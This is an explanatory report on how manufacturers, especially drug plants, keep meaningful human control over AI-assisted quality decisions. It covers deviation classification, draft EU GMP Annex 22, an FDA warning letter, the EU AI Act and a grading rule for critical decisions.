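# Keeping people in control of critical quality decisions made with AI: procedures, risk controls, robot pilots and measures

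## Quality decisions made with AI and what it means for a person to control them

A quality decision is a decision on whether a product, process or record meets its requirements. An inspector who rejects a scratched refrigerator door makes one, and so does a manager who holds back a batch of vaccine because a sterilisation record is missing. Manufacturers now use image-recognition software to sort good parts from defective ones, and language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, to process written fault reports and suggest how serious each fault is. Some quality decisions are critical, meaning that a wrong one can directly harm users, product quality or the accuracy of records. Organisations generally want a person to stay in control of critical decisions, but they can mean quite different things by control. Drug manufacturing illustrates these differences well because its rules specify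 who decides what.

### One fault, from the report to the signature

Staff in a drug plant work from standard operating procedures (SOPs), the approved written instructions for how to do a task, who does it and what they record. When something departs from an approved procedure or specification, they record a deviation. *What is a deviation?*, a note from GMP-Verlag, a publisher of manufacturing guidance, points out that the term has no universal definition, so each company has to define it for itself.

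Vaccine plants keep their filling rooms at a higher pressure than the surroundings so that dirty air stays out. If the pressure drifts outside its limits, an operator reports the reading and someone has to classify the fault by risk. WHO's *Deviation Handling and Quality Risk Management* (2013), a non-binding guidance note for vaccine makers, uses the classes minor (low risk), major (medium risk) and critical (high risk). The reviewer first asks whether the event could affect the product or a process parameter, and whether it contradicts an approved instruction. If both answers are no, the event is an incident and goes in the logbook. Otherwise it is a deviation. A deviation is minor if it affects no quality attribute, critical process parameter or critical equipment. If it does affect any of these, it is major when harm to the patient is unlikely and critical when harm is highly probable.

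A deviation's class can depend on where it occurs. WHO lists an out-of-limits pressure difference as minor in a low-grade washing area but major in an aseptic filling area, where staff fill containers under sterile conditions. The filling-room fault is therefore probably major.

A deviation's class determines how much work follows. For a minor deviation, staff describe the fault, correct it, check the correction and file the record. For a major or critical one, they also decide what to do with the batch, look for the root cause, and take corrective and preventive action (CAPA) to remove the cause and stop the fault recurring. If the reviewer wrongly marks the filling-room fault as minor, nobody has to find out why the pressure dropped. WHO guards against this error by treating an event as a deviation when in doubt, allowing repeated minor deviations to count as a major one, and, where no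 risk analysis exists, treating every process parameter as potentially critical until data show otherwise.

The quality unit signs off on quality decisions. Its staff have formal authority to approve or reject products and procedures independently of production. US federal regulations make this a legal duty. eCFR's *§ 211.22 Responsibilities of quality control unit* gives the unit its power to approve or reject, and *§ 211.192 Production record review* requires it to review and approve all production and control records. The last step is batch release, the decision that a batch may go on sale. Under PIC/S's *Chapter 1*, a consultation draft from an international group of medicines inspectorates, a Qualified Person (an expert with specific legal responsibilities) must certify each batch before it goes on sale.

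*Transforming Pharmaceutical Quality with GAMP® AI Guardrails* (Stoop and Walia, 2026) proposes a version of this path that uses AI. A language model extracts the type of deviation, the affected product and any signs of severity from the report. Other software finds the relevant records and scores their fitness from 0 to 100. If the score is below 60, the AI switches off and staff investigate by hand. Otherwise, the system multiplies scores from 1 to 10 for severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection, and the result helps to set the route. In a hypothetical example, visible particles in a sterile injectable drug receive a risk score of 10 × 3 × 2 = 60. That score would normally put the case on the second-strictest route, but the severity score alone moves it to the strictest because patient safety is at stake. On that route, experts must check every AI-generated hypothesis before the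 investigation proceeds.

A person still signs at the end, but the language model now comes first, and its output affects how closely anyone looks at the case. Suppose a badly written report had led the model to miss the particles, and severity had come out at 5. The product of the scores would be 30, and the case would take a route meant for small process slips, where human review is closer to a routine check.

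### Four ways to share the decision

Plants can divide the classification between a person and an AI in at least four ways. The quickest way to distinguish these arrangements is to ask what happens when the person does nothing.

| Arrangement | What happens to a fault report | If the person does nothing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The person decides and AI informs | AI retrieves similar past deviations; the reviewer picks the class | The report has no class and stays open |
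| AI proposes and the person approves | AI fills in "major"; the reviewer signs or changes it | The report waits |
| AI acts and the person sees exceptions | AI classes routine reports and sends doubtful or severe ones to a reviewer | Routine reports go through; exceptions wait |
| AI acts and the person watches totals | AI classes every report; a manager looks at weekly counts | Every report goes through |

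Some people in the field would use AI only to inform decisions. *It's not the AI,… it's the way you use it* (Mayer-Negm, 2025) draws on expert interviews about deviation and CAPA work, where rushed closures and routine findings of "human error" are common complaints. It proposes using language models as devil's advocates to challenge an investigator's reasoning, while leaving the decision to the investigator.

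Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, state the do-nothing question more exactly. A person is a "gate" if the process cannot produce a decision without them, and a "switch" if it can but they are able to stop or change the result. Baum and Laux reserve "human in the loop" for the gate. On that reading, the phrase applies when a person must act before a particular AI output takes effect, for example by approving a proposed class or reviewing an exception.

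Cheng and Cheng (2026), in *A Decoupled Human-in-the-Loop System for Controlled Autonomy in Agentic Workflows*, use "human in the loop" differently, for systems where AI drives the decisions and people step in selectively. They use "AI in the loop" for systems where AI assists and a person keeps the final decision. Two plants could therefore both report that they keep humans in the loop and run very different operations.

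Sending only exceptions to a person saves a lot of labour, but the plant then depends on the rule that selects them. A common rule is a confidence threshold. The plant acts on the model's output if its score is above the threshold and sends the case to a reviewer if it is below, so no reviewer sees a report that the model gets wrong with high confidence.

*LAAF* (2026), an accountability framework for applications built on language models, calls watching totals human-on-the-loop monitoring. A manager who sees that the share of major deviations has halved in a month can order a retraining of the model, but cannot undo a classification that has already let a batch through. Baum and Laux add that a weekly review still gives control over individual cases if the classifications stay provisional until the review is over.

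A plant can use different arrangements for different decisions. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends layering them according to the stakes. In *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), Gaube, Langer and colleagues argue for at least three layers of oversight: people who can correct single outputs in real time, people who watch the system's behaviour across many cases, and people who enforce legal and contractual duties.

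### Tracking and tracing

A person can be required to approve every decision and still control none of them. Baum and Laux give the example of someone who clicks "approve" each time without judging the decision, and they think a well-prepared switch may protect better. This person lacks what is usually called meaningful human control. The term comes from the debate on autonomous weapons, where campaigners and governments wanted people to remain in charge of the use of force and morally responsible for it.

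Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) gave a philosophical account of meaningful human control in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*. They started from John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility, in which a person controls an action if the mechanism behind it responds to reasons and is the person's own. They extended that mechanism to include machines and derived two necessary conditions for such control, tracking and tracing.

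Tracking means that the whole system, people and machines together, responds to the relevant human reasons and facts. A system passes the test for tracking if the outcome would have been different had the facts differed in a way that matters. An image classifier failed this test when it separated wolves from huskies very well, but did so by relying on the snow in the background of the wolf pictures. A fault classifier could fail the same way. WHO gives a brief power cut in a warehouse as an example of a harmless incident, but it is harmless only because nothing in that warehouse is sensitive to temperature. A model trained on many such reports might learn that all warehouse power cuts are harmless and score well, then misclassify a power cut in a cold store full of vaccine.

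Tracing means that the outcome leads back to at least one person who designs or uses the system. That same person must understand what the system can do and what effects it may have, and also that people may rightly hold them to account for those effects. Organisations can easily go wrong by leaving these two kinds of understanding with different people. In the military example, the programmers know the machine's limits but assume that the commanders are responsible for its use, while the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the machine. The factory equivalent would be a data team that knows the model was trained on hardly any filling-room faults, and a quality reviewer who signs its output believing that it was trained on plenty.

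Neither condition requires a person at the moment of decision. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say that control can work at a distance, through design and sound procedures. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* is stricter and holds that a system fails the tracking condition if it runs by itself and allows intervention only in extreme cases. The original account seems more persuasive, since a well-built automatic reject station can respond to the right facts without anyone standing beside it. Its weakness is that it leaves open how much responsiveness is enough, and whose reasons count when a factory's production manager wants to ship and its quality unit wants to hold.

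### Competence, time, information and authority

*When Does AI Augment Work?* (Wu, Ziems and colleagues, 2026) argues that oversight has little value unless the reviewer can follow what the system has done, dispute it and overrule it, which requires competence, time, information and authority. The paper stresses that competence fades. An organisation has to give reviewers enough real review work, and enough exposure to AI failures, to keep their skills current.

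Other work from the same year gives similar lists. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) uses the phrase "fictional human oversight" for cases where the reviewer cannot in practice judge independently, and adds incentives to the list of what a reviewer may lack. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* is more specific about authority and says that overriding the AI must not harm the career of a reviewer who is measured on throughput. Gaube and colleagues warn of oversight that makes people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do it.

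This agreement is weaker evidence than it may look. The paper by Wu and colleagues grew out of a workshop, and its conditions for control rest on argument, not experiment. The works also draw on some of the same earlier literature, and Baum and Laux both helped write *Keeping an Eye on AI*. Still, a reviewer seems to need all four conditions.

A reviewer who signs 200 AI-classified fault reports an hour has 18 seconds for each. That may be enough to check a photograph of a scratched door panel. To check the class of the filling-room fault, the reviewer would need at least the original report, the pressure log and a list of the batches in the room at the time. The reviewer could not go through these in 18 seconds, so having access to them would not help. If the screen shows only an AI-written summary and a proposed class, the reviewer can judge whether the two fit together but not whether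 either is right.

The reviewer may start out competent, but at this pace gets none of the substantive practice needed to maintain that competence. The reviewer probably has authority on paper, but spending ten minutes on one doubtful report puts them 33 reports behind, and if management tracks the number of signatures, every override counts against them. *LAAF* notes repeated warnings in the literature that review becomes ceremonial when reviewers are overloaded or the output is fluent enough, and this reviewer may well face both conditions.

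Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's conditions give a slightly different result. If the reviewer signs whatever appears, the facts of the fault can influence the outcome only through the model. The system might still meet the tracking condition if the model is very good, but the reviewer would have contributed nothing. The reviewer does not meet the tracing condition, because they sign without the understanding it requires. Responsibility may instead trace back to the manager who set the rate of 200 an hour, provided the manager knew what that rate would do to the review. Similarly, a drunk driver is responsible for a crash because of the earlier choice to drink. If nobody knew, there is a responsibility gap. The reviewer is not entirely excused, since on this account operators have a duty to check whether a system lets them do what they ought to do, and designers have a duty to make that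 check feasible.

A plant with an excellent model and an engineer who understands it and answers for it could therefore satisfy the philosophical account even if its reviewer did nothing useful, but it would fail the four conditions. The four conditions are the better test for a plant that relies on the signature as a safeguard, because they concern the person who signs.

### How human involvement became a figure to report

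The wish to count human involvement grew out of a wider argument about factories. "Industry 4.0" meant linking machines, sensors and software so that production could run largely on data, and "Quality 4.0" applied the same technology to quality management. In *Transforming Quality 4.0 towards Resilient Operator 5.0 needs*, Hattinger and Stylidis (2023) objected that Quality 4.0 had no place for the operator as a decision maker, and they wanted operators to use data alongside their own experience and judgement. This more human-centric programme became known as "Industry 5.0". Herrmann (2026), in *Organizational Practices and Socio-Technical Design of Human-Centered AI*, similarly defines human-centred AI as an approach that keeps human contributions relevant by having a human in the loop. Herrmann also gives a practical reason for this, which is that strict human oversight lets an organisation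 use less reliable AI for the sake of efficiency.

It is less clear how this aim became a reported number. The most likely explanation is that a company that calls itself human-centric needs evidence of it, and the share of decisions with a person in the loop is easy to count. Figures of this kind already circulate. Lantu, Lestari and Putri (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop*, reviewed 134 publications on highly automated manufacturing and put human participation at 85% in 2020 and 40% in 2025, with human-in-the-loop systems accounting for 42% of operations. They also name the lack of standardised performance metrics as a critical gap in the research. Without such a metric, it is hard to know what the 42% is a share of, or whether it would include the reviewer with 18 seconds per report, who would score 100% on a measure based only on signatures.

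## What regulators ask of the human reviewer

A signature alone proves little, so a regulator who wants real review has to specify what the reviewer must do and what the firm must record. The most detailed attempt so far is PIC/S's *Annex 22*, a six-page draft on AI for the EU guidelines on good manufacturing practice (GMP), the rules for making medicines. Plants outside Europe must also meet EU GMP if they export there (Drapeau, 2026, *Europe Tried to Ban Generative AI From Critical GMP*). The draft is not in force, and the final text may differ.

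### Where Annex 22 gives people a job

The draft covers AI models in critical applications, those that directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity. It allows only models that are static (they do not learn during use) and deterministic (the same input always gives the same output). Plants should not use generative AI, including large language models, for critical work. They may use it for non-critical work if qualified, trained staff are always responsible for checking that the outputs suit their purpose.

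That is the only place where the draft requires a human in the loop unconditionally. A plant that has thoroughly tested a static image classifier could let it reject vials without a person approving each one. The European Commission's *Stakeholders’ Consultation on EudraLex Volume 4* fits this reading, since it describes the annex as providing for human review "when necessary".

Much therefore depends on which uses count as critical, but the draft never explains "direct impact". If a language model proposes a class for the pressure fault in the vaccine filling room, a firm could call the impact indirect because the model does not touch the product and a person signs the class. But if the fault is classed as minor, nobody has to find the cause, so an inspector could just as reasonably call the use critical. In its comments on the draft, the International Society for Pharmaceutical Engineering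 (ISPE, 2025) warned that firms might read the scope too cautiously and put off using AI.

The wording may change. McGhee (2026), in *Innovation and Regulation*, summarises a talk by Ib Alstrup, the Danish inspector who is the drafting group's rapporteur. According to the summary, which no agency has vetted, the group is considering language aimed at high-impact errors that are hard to detect. That language would probably cover the fault classifier, because a serious fault filed as minor is easy to miss afterwards.

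Clause 3.1 calls for a detailed description of a model's intended use before testing. The description must cover common and rare variations in the input, the model's limitations, and inputs that could be wrong or biased. An expert in the process, such as an engineer who knows the filling line, is responsible for the description.

In Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI*, compliance consultant Sachin Bhandari describes a case in which reviewers missed a model's errors. A client had built a tool that read incident reports and proposed a risk class for each deviation. The quality team approved every class, and each looked reasonable. When the firm compared a few months of results by site, it found that one site's deviations were always classed as medium or low. The model had been trained on data from a sterile manufacturing site, but this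 site did packaging. Its reports lacked words such as "sterile" that the model relied on, so the model scored the events too low, including some that should have been high risk. The firm now requires a formal change and an assessment before anyone uses the tool at a site it was not trained on.

This is one consultant's anecdote and it includes no counts, but the mechanism is believable. A proper description under clause 3.1 would have listed the kinds of site the model could handle, and someone could have asked about packaging before the first report came in. The approvers had little chance of noticing the problem because they saw one report at a time.

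Under clause 4.2, the process expert is responsible for setting the pass mark, again before testing starts. Clause 4.3 says the firm should not set that mark below what its existing process already achieves. If inspectors now catch 90 of every 100 defective vials, the model has to catch at least 90, and presumably must not throw away more good vials than the inspectors do. But the firm needs to know how many defects its inspectors catch, and Drapeau says that most organisations have never measured this. ISPE objects that AI may change a process so much that no direct comparison is possible. That seems right for some uses, but not for a camera that replaces people inspecting the same vials.

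Under clause 8.2, the system records during testing which features of the input led to each result, for instance with a heat map over the image, and someone reviews those features before the firm approves the test results. This review could expose a classifier that recognises wolves by the snow behind them. The draft does not say who does the review. It also covers these features only during testing, so a reviewer in daily work may never see them.

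Under clause 9.2, a model needs a confidence threshold, and the firm should consider having it return "undecided" when its confidence is very low. The draft does not specify what happens to an undecided vial. The obvious choice is to send it to a person, but the firm has to write that into its own procedure.

### Less testing in exchange for a monitored reviewer

Clauses 3.3 and 10.5 apply when a person makes the decision, the model only supplies an input to it, and the firm has put less effort into testing the model. The description of intended use then has to state the operator's responsibility. The firm has to keep records of the review and monitor the operator's training and "consistent performance" as it would for any other manual process. Depending on how critical the process is and how well the firm tested the model, a person may have to review or test every output.

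Pharmaceutical Online describes this as a trade, which is a fair reading. Two plants might use the same inspection camera. One tests it against a large set of vials with known defects, shows that it outperforms the inspectors, and lets it sort by itself. The other tests it lightly and has an inspector confirm each result. The second plant does less testing, but it also has to show that the inspector reviews consistently. Bhandari thinks this is the harder task, since most teams have far more practice at testing software.

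The draft does not specify how much testing a firm may skip for a given amount of review. It also calls for consistency, but a reviewer who approves everything is perfectly consistent without being accurate. A strict inspector could argue that firms must measure errors here, as they do in other manual processes, but the draft does not prescribe a method. Of the four things a reviewer needs, the draft covers only competence, through training. It does not specify how long a reviewer gets per case, what the screen must show, or whether overriding the model carries a penalty.

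According to Drapeau, the less assurance a firm has about the model, the more it needs about the reviewer. That works only if a good reviewer can make up for a poorly tested model. In Bhandari's case the approvers could not, because the error was invisible in any single report. Reviewing each report more carefully might have caught a few of the worst misclassifications, but testing the model on packaging reports would have exposed the fault directly.

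ISPE objects to clause 10.5 for a different reason. It considers the provision that every output may need review too prescriptive, and proposes that software monitor for anomalies and alert an expert when a result crosses a preset limit. The reviewer would then see only exceptions, which would not have helped the packaging site unless someone had set a limit on the share of low-risk classes.

### The dispute over generative AI

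The consultation on the draft ran from July to 7 October 2025. The European Medicines Agency (EMA, 2026) reported about 1,300 comments. McGhee reports 5,600, but that may include comments on the two other documents in the same consultation, since one of them, the revised Annex 11 on computerised systems, received about 2,900 according to *European GMP Regulations* (Paris, 2026). Inspectors originally worked on Annex 11 alone and split AI off into its own annex during 2025, according to EMA's *Annual report of the Good Manufacturing and Distribution Practice Inspectors Working Group* (2026).

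Many of the comments opposed a categorical ban on particular technologies, and EMA reopened the question. It held a workshop on 30 June and 1 July 2026 to discuss whether guardrails (technical and procedural limits around a model) could make generative AI acceptable in critical uses. Brendan Cuddy, who chairs the inspectors' working group, said the drafters had to decide whether to judge a model by its impact on patients and products instead of by whether it is deterministic (O'Connell, 2026, *What Reliance, Annex 1, And AI Mean For The Future Of GMP*).

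In February 2026, EMA expected to publish the final annex by the end of the year. EMA's *Final Minutes* (2026), from a meeting on 16 June, moved publication to early 2027. That date is compatible with the inspectors' work plan, which Drapeau cites and which has the final text going to the European Commission in the last quarter of 2026. Pharmaceutical Online still described the annex as a consultation draft on 4 November 2026.

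The case for keeping the exclusion starts with how language models fail. In McGhee's summary, Alstrup says that they produce false information that sounds confident and that their training pushes them to answer even when they lack the information. Alstrup also doubts that human review works for large volumes of output, because people grow less vigilant over time, particularly when the model is usually right.

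Drapeau, a consultant to drug makers, adds that four of the draft's own controls are hard to apply to a language model:

- The plant must keep test data separate from training data, but it has usually never seen what the model was trained on.
- The plant must record what led to a result, but a model that explains itself only generates more text, which may not describe how it reached the answer.
- The plant must set a confidence threshold, but the probability a model gives to its next words does not measure whether they are true.
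- The plant must control changes to the model, but a vendor can alter a hosted model without the plant being able to tell.

Two of these problems look solvable. The draft allows a firm to collect test data after training, so a plant could use deviation reports written after the model came out. It could also run a model with downloadable weights on its own servers, where no vendor can change it. The problems with explanations and confidence are harder, and they matter most to a human reviewer, who would otherwise use the explanation to check the result and the confidence score to decide where to look.

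Those who want a risk-based rule say the draft sets its limit in the wrong place. ISPE argues that risk comes in degrees and that international guidance already sorts process models into three levels of impact. ISPE would allow generative AI in critical uses when a firm has evaluated it rigorously and can justify it. IFPMA's *Artificial intelligence in pharmaceutical manufacturing* (2026), a position paper from the international trade body for research-based drug companies, calls the draft very prescriptive and restrictive. It suggests that regulators may hold digital tools to a higher standard than people. Drapeau makes the related point that drug makers already validate biological tests whose results vary from run to run.

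The critics seem to have the better argument on determinism. Bhandari's classifier would have been no safer if it had given the same wrong class every time. A rule based on impact would also cover a static model that nobody had tested on the right data. But the critics are less convincing on what would replace the ban. McGhee lists three options: keep the exclusion, allow language models with human review, or allow them with technical guardrails. The human-review option depends on people catching errors in large volumes of fluent text. Even IFPMA, which wants looser rules, acknowledges an inherent risk that human oversight will erode, and thinks the human-like outputs of language models may increase that risk.

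EMA does not appear to have settled this either. EMA's *Good manufacturing practice* lists questions for the workshop, including how much human oversight a plant still needs once it has guardrails, and whether there are critical decisions for which no combination of the two is enough. EMA's *Draft agenda Annex 22 Expert Workshop* (2026) assigned all six topics to speakers from industry associations and allotted 35 minutes to human oversight. The drafting group reviewed the contributions in private the next day. The open session was therefore likely to present the case for a risk-based rule more fully than the case against it.

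### The FDA's letter to Purolea

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has already acted against a firm that relied on AI without reviewing what the AI produced. *Purolea Cosmetics Lab MARCS-CMS 722591* (2026) is a warning letter the agency sent on 2 April to a small maker of homeopathic drugs in Michigan. The owner had told inspectors that the firm used AI agents to help it comply with FDA regulations. The agents wrote drug specifications, procedures, and master production or control records, which tell staff how to make a product and what to record.

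The FDA found that nobody had adequately reviewed these documents, and cited 21 CFR 211.22(c), which makes the quality unit responsible for approving or rejecting procedures and specifications. It also cited the unit for failing to ensure that the firm had procedures and followed them (211.22(d)), that someone reviewed batch records before release (211.22(a)), or that production and process controls were adequate (211.100(a)).

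The firm had also sold its products without process validation, the work of showing that a process reliably gives an acceptable product. When inspectors raised this, the owner replied that the AI agent had never mentioned the requirement. Such an omission is harder to catch than a wrong number in a specification, because a reviewer who does not already know the rules can check what a document contains and still miss what it leaves out.

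In its letter to Purolea, the FDA said that if the firm resumes production and uses AI for GMP work, an authorised person from its quality unit must review and clear "any output or recommendations from an AI agent". That is stricter than Annex 22, which allows some automatic decisions. But the letter supports only limited conclusions because it addresses one firm, which also had insects and filth in its plant and released products without testing them for microbes. The FDA relied on rules much older than AI agents, and the AI failures concerned documents. The letter gives no guidance on how closely a competent plant should review thousands of AI classifications.

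### Which quality tools the EU AI Act reaches

The EU AI Act applies across industries, but its main rules on human oversight cover only systems it classes as high-risk. Article 14 binds the provider, the company that develops the system or has it developed. The provider must design it so that people can oversee it effectively. Those people must be able to do the following, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

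- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output with less checking than it needs
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output
- intervene in the system or stop it

Article 26 applies to the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. The deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, keep the logs it controls for at least six months, and tell workers before it uses a high-risk system at their workplace. Together, the two articles cover the reviewer's competence, information and authority, but not the time needed for review, unless "support" is read to include it.

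These duties do not apply yet. The law firm Cooley explains that Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them because the technical standards were late. For stand-alone systems in listed areas such as employment and education, the start date moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI built into regulated products such as medical devices, it moved from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

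Most quality tools will probably not count as high-risk even then. A system is high-risk if its use is on the Act's list of sensitive areas, or if it is a regulated product or a safety component of one and that product needs an outside conformity assessment. Software that controls the dose in an infusion pump may well qualify. A camera that checks finished pumps for cracks generally would not, because it is not part of the pump. Medicines law is not among the product laws that trigger the high-risk rules, so an AI system that inspects vials or classifies deviations would normally fall outside them too. The 2026 regulation also narrowed the definition of a safety component and left AI in machinery largely to machinery law.

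Employment is an exception that quality managers could easily overlook. The list of sensitive areas includes AI that monitors and evaluates workers' performance. If a plant used AI to score its reviewers, perhaps to satisfy clause 3.3 of Annex 22, the scoring tool could be high-risk even though the defect classifier they reviewed was not.

A general duty on AI literacy does apply to ordinary quality tools. It used to require firms to ensure that their staff were competent enough in AI. According to Cooley, the 2026 regulation tasks the Commission and member states with supporting firms in this, which reduces what a firm has to prove.

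### Who may release a product

Rules for quality systems are older and contain little about AI, but they require a firm to define who has authority. Since 2 February 2026, device makers selling in the US have had to follow the FDA's Quality Management System Regulation (QMSR), which incorporates ISO 13485:2016, the international quality standard for medical devices. Under that standard, top management must document who has responsibility and authority, and must give people who perform or verify quality work the independence they need. The firm must record who authorised the release of a product and, if it accepts a product that fails its specification, who allowed that. It must also validate software used in production or in the quality system, with effort in proportion to the risk.

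Makers of appliances and electronics often follow ISO 9001, a general quality standard that is voluntary unless a customer or contract requires it. The 2015 edition has similar but less detailed requirements. Management must assign responsibilities and authorities, release records must trace to the person who authorised the release, and records of faulty output must identify the authority that decided what to do with it.

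These rules establish who made the decision, but not whether that person examined anything. A manager could authorise a lot of 10,000 circuit boards after a camera had passed every one, without looking at any of the images, and the record would still contain the right name. A firm might argue that whoever approved the camera's acceptance rule authorised every release made under it. The standards do not clearly settle whether this counts as authorisation, so the firm has to decide in its own procedures.

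The texts differ in legal force as well as in content:

| Text | Standing | What it demands of people | What it leaves to the firm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Draft Annex 22 (PIC/S) | Draft; publication expected in early 2027 | An expert answers for intended use and pass marks; someone reviews the model's features; where testing is reduced, the firm monitors the operator and records the review | How much testing review can replace; time per case; how to measure the reviewer |
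| Purolea letter (FDA) | Warning to one firm under existing US drug rules | An authorised person from the quality unit reviews and clears AI output used for GMP work | How to review, and how to find what the AI left out |
| AI Act, Article 14 | High-risk systems only; from December 2027 or August 2028 | The provider makes it possible to understand, override and stop the system | Which oversight measures fit the risk |
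| AI Act, Article 26 | Same systems and dates | The deployer assigns people with competence, training, authority and support | Staffing, workload and time per case |
| QMSR and ISO 13485:2016 | Binding on device makers selling in the US | Documented authority and independence; a named person for each release or accepted exception | What that person must examine before authorising |
| ISO 9001:2015 | Voluntary unless a contract requires it | Assigned authority; release traceable to a person | Whether approving an automatic rule counts as authorising each release |

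## Listing the AI-assisted decisions and marking the critical ones

A plant can only control the AI-assisted decisions it knows about, so it needs a decision register. This lists every such decision at a site, with its volume, its criticality and how it reaches a person. A list of software is a poor substitute because one program can do several jobs with different risks. FDA's *Computer Software Assurance for Production and Quality System Software* (2025), a guidance for medical device makers, recommends looking at each function separately. In one of its examples, recording the times and temperatures of a curing process in a spreadsheet carries little risk, but a formula that uses those readings to judge how well the process is performing may need its own validation. A new edition, FDA's *Computer Software Assurance for Production and Quality Management System Software* (2026), has replaced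 this guidance and also takes a risk-based approach.

### Walking the process

A team can build the register by following one item, such as a batch or a complaint, from its arrival to its last record. The team needs people who do the work and someone who can read the software's logs. At each step, the team asks whether a different AI output would have changed what happened next.

Suppose a hospital emails a complaint about a cloudy vial. Software extracts the lot number from the email. A model scores how serious the complaint looks, and the system closes it if the score is low. Otherwise, the complaint joins a queue that the software sorts by urgency and a person works through. AI affects the outcome at three points, though the plant may think of this as one AI tool with a person at the end. If the software extracts the wrong lot number, for instance, nobody will connect the complaint with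 others about the same lot.

The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* has a useful test for steps that are hard to classify, although it was written for decisions about people, such as who gets a benefit or a permit. A system is in scope if it replaces or assists human judgement at any point, even when an officer makes the final decision. This includes systems that produce scores, recommendations or summaries, but not software that only checks a form for empty fields. A pilot is in scope if its outputs affect real clients, so by the same logic a plant should list a pilot that runs on batches it intends to sell.

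Some AI-assisted decisions that affect quality are made outside the quality department. *Human-in-the-Loop AI Use in Ongoing Process Verification in the Pharmaceutical Industry* (Romero-Obon, Rouaz-El-Hajoui and colleagues, 2025) describes AI in visual inspection and deviation analysis, where a team would expect it, and in predictive maintenance, which engineers usually run. In a sterile plant, a failing machine can compromise sterility, so a model that leads engineers to postpone a repair belongs in the register.

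For each decision, the team records at least:

- the owner, who needs the competence and authority to change how the plant handles it
- the monthly volume, counted from logs
- what happens if the output is wrong, whether it passes something bad or rejects something good
- whether the plant can undo the decision, and until when
- whether a person acts before the output takes effect, and in how many cases

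### An example plant

The table uses invented figures for an invented plant that makes sterile injectable drugs. The plant's microbial plates are dishes of growth medium that pick up bacteria and mould from the air and surfaces of the clean rooms. The laboratory incubates the plates and looks for colonies.

| Decision | Owner | What AI does | Monthly volume | A person acts first | AI acts alone |
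| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Batch release | Head of quality | Summarises the batch record; a person signs | 40 | 40 | 0 |
| Deviation classification | Deviations manager | Proposes a class; a person approves | 120 | 120 | 0 |
| Complaint triage | Complaints manager | Closes some complaints and sends the rest to a person | 300 | 90 | 210 |
| Microbial plate reading | Head of microbiology | Clears some plates and sends the rest to a person | 2,000 | 100 | 1,900 |
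| Training drafts | Training manager | Drafts slides for a trainer to edit | Not counted | – | – |

Excluding training drafts, the plant makes 2,460 AI-assisted decisions a month. A person acts first in 350 of them, and AI acts alone in the other 2,110. Listing systems instead of decisions would obscure how often AI acts alone, because all four systems have a person somewhere in the process.

### Where decisions hide

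The team should count AI-assisted decisions from logs as well as interviews, because people may overlook decisions that create no work for them. Asked what the plate reader decides, the head of microbiology would probably mention the 100 doubtful plates that reach the staff, but not the 1,900 cleared plates that need no further work.

The split between the 1,900 plates AI clears and the 100 sent to a person also depends on a confidence threshold, which an engineer may have set once, when the plant installed the reader. If the engineer relaxed it so that AI cleared 1,950 plates, only 50 would reach a person, and no individual plate record would show the change. Draft Annex 22 from PIC/S assigns responsibility for the pass mark but not for the threshold, so the register should record who set the threshold, when and why.

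Summaries are harder to recognise as decisions because a person still reads something and signs. But the AI selects what to include, and in a long batch record that selection may determine what the signer looks at. If the record contains three deviations and the summary mentions two, the page still looks complete and the signer has no reason to search for a third. In Pharmaceutical Online's *Implementing AI Solutions In GMP While Managing Risk*, Arif Azad, a validation director at Pfizer, suggests that lighter controls may be enough where a tool only organises information. That seems reasonable for a tool that sorts files by date, but less so for one that writes summaries.

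An AI-drafted specification can do more damage than any of these because staff use it for every batch. Purolea, the firm in the FDA's warning letter, used AI to write its specifications. If a draft allowed 0.5% of an impurity where the safe limit is 0.1%, the laboratory would pass every batch between the two figures. Repeating the test would not reveal the error because the laboratory would compare the result with the same wrong limit. The register should also note how many later decisions depend on such a draft, since a monthly volume of one would greatly understate its importance. The example plant writes its specifications without AI.

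### A grading rule

Drug makers usually assess risk under Q9, a guideline from the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), a body of drug regulators and industry groups. The current version, EMA's *ICH guideline Q9 (R1) on quality risk management* (2023), defines risk as the combination of the probability and severity of harm. Some of the methods it covers also consider detectability, the ability to discover a hazard. Harm includes damage to health from a shortage, so wrongly rejecting a batch of a scarce drug can also cause harm.

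That definition of risk does not include reversibility, but using it has a precedent. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, which sorts automated systems into four levels of impact, takes account of how long a decision lasts and whether officials can reverse it. An earlier version, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, ranked brief, reversible decisions lowest and irreversible, perpetual ones highest.

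A plant could combine severity, reversibility and later detection by asking three questions about each decision. No regulator prescribes this rule.

1. If the output were wrong and its reviewer missed the error, could that harm a user, let a defective product through or leave a false quality record?
2. Could the plant still undo the decision before the harm occurred?
3. Would a later check that does not rely on the AI output very probably reveal the error in time?

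A decision is critical if the answer to the first question is yes and the answer to at least one of the other two is no. If the team does not know an answer, it should choose the one that makes the decision critical, as WHO does for process parameters. Draft Annex 22 uses the phrase "direct impact" in its description of critical use but does not define it. Under this rule, the impact is direct if nothing reliable would stop a wrong output from causing harm.

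| Decision | Possible result of an error | Can the plant undo it in time? | Would a later check catch it? | Grade |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Batch release | An unsafe batch goes on sale | Not once patients have received doses | No | Critical |
| Deviation classification | Nobody investigates a serious fault | Yes, until the batch goes on sale | Not reliably | Critical |
| Complaint triage | A report of patient harm goes unread | Partly; staff can reopen it, but patients may still be using the product | Only if similar complaints accumulate | Critical |
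| Microbial plate reading | Contamination in a filling room goes unrecorded | Only while the laboratory keeps the plate | Not reliably | Critical |
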